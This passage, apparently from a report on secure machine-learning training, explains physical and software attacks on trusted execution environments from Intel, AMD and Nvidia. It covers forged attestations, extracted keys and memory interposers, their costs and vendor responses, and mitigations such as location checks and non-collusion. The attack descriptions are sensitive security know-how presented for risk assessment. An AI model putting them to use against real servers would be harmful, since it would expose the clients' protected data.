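| TEE.fail | Physical access, control of the operating system and under $1,000 of equipment | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop | One brief visit, control of the server's software and $159 of parts | Intel TDX attestation, and the private memory of TDX virtual machines in the default mode |

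The $159 excludes development and assembly. Intel TDX also has a mode that better protects other customers' virtual machines, but DDRop can forge an attestation in that mode too. The attacker starts a backdoored virtual machine and makes it appear to be running a trusted program.

TEE.fail has an even broader effect, because an attacker with one extracted Intel key can sign false attestations for any machine, including one without a TEE. The attacker needs physical access to only one suitable server, and it doesn't have to be the one the clients use. Chuang and colleagues also got work run outside any TEE to pass the attestation check for Nvidia's protected graphics processors. In a system like Google's, a forged attestation could carry the fingerprint of the published program, so the log would show nothing unusual.

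These attacks exploit a compromise that made TEEs practical for large workloads. To protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB, Intel gave up some of the safeguards in its earlier processors. The newer encryption turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext every time, so an observer can recognize repeated values. It also doesn't reveal whether a value is current, so if a program replaces 12 with 30 but the change never reaches memory, the processor later reads 12 and detects no error. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that removing the repeated ciphertexts requires new hardware.

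The manufacturers consider physical attacks outside the scope of what their products should withstand. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, that it planned no mitigations. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. In response to Battering RAM, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it.

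Some attacks need no physical access. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) and *Mior* (XCA, 2026) describe ways for malicious software on the host to forge AMD attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows that software alone can extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan generation of server processors derives its attestation keys. *SKYFALL* describes an attack that reads data from AMD's protected virtual machines. Manufacturers can often fix such flaws with updates, but the interposer attacks are likely to remain possible until operators replace their processors.

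### When the operator owns the machine

Physical attacks are a concern even for a server in a guarded building. *TEE Anchor* notes that data centers run by cloud providers are harder to attack this way, but guards protect the machines from outsiders. In secure training, clients don't want to trust the operator, which may employ the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point to rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and governments that compel access.

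The *AMD SEV-SNP* primer describes the resulting contradiction. The company that owns a cloud server usually also runs the software that manages its virtual machines. AMD's security model distrusts the company as the operator of that software but trusts it not to tamper with the hardware. This makes sense if the main danger is a hacked administrator account or a single dishonest employee, but less sense if clients fear the company as a whole.

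Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks because they require great sophistication and because no mitigation was known. The first reason is now weaker. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for the necessary equipment, but their own cost less than $1,000. The second reason still largely applies.

They also make a good argument for using TEEs despite these weaknesses. A breach requires both a flaw in the hardware and an operator willing to exploit it, whereas on an ordinary server a dishonest operator is enough. An operator that wants to cheat may have to send someone to alter a machine, which is riskier than changing a line of code.

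Clients can reduce the risk further by accepting only processors in known, secure places. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain services began to introduce such checks after TEE.fail. The checks help most if the data center's owner is independent of the organization that runs the training. For example, ten hospitals could have one company run the software on another company's machines. A physical attack would then normally require the two companies to work together, so the hospitals would be relying on non-collusion, as they would with several servers.

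Eichner and colleagues suggest combining TEEs with calculations split among several parties, so that the data stays protected if a TEE fails. They leave this to future work.
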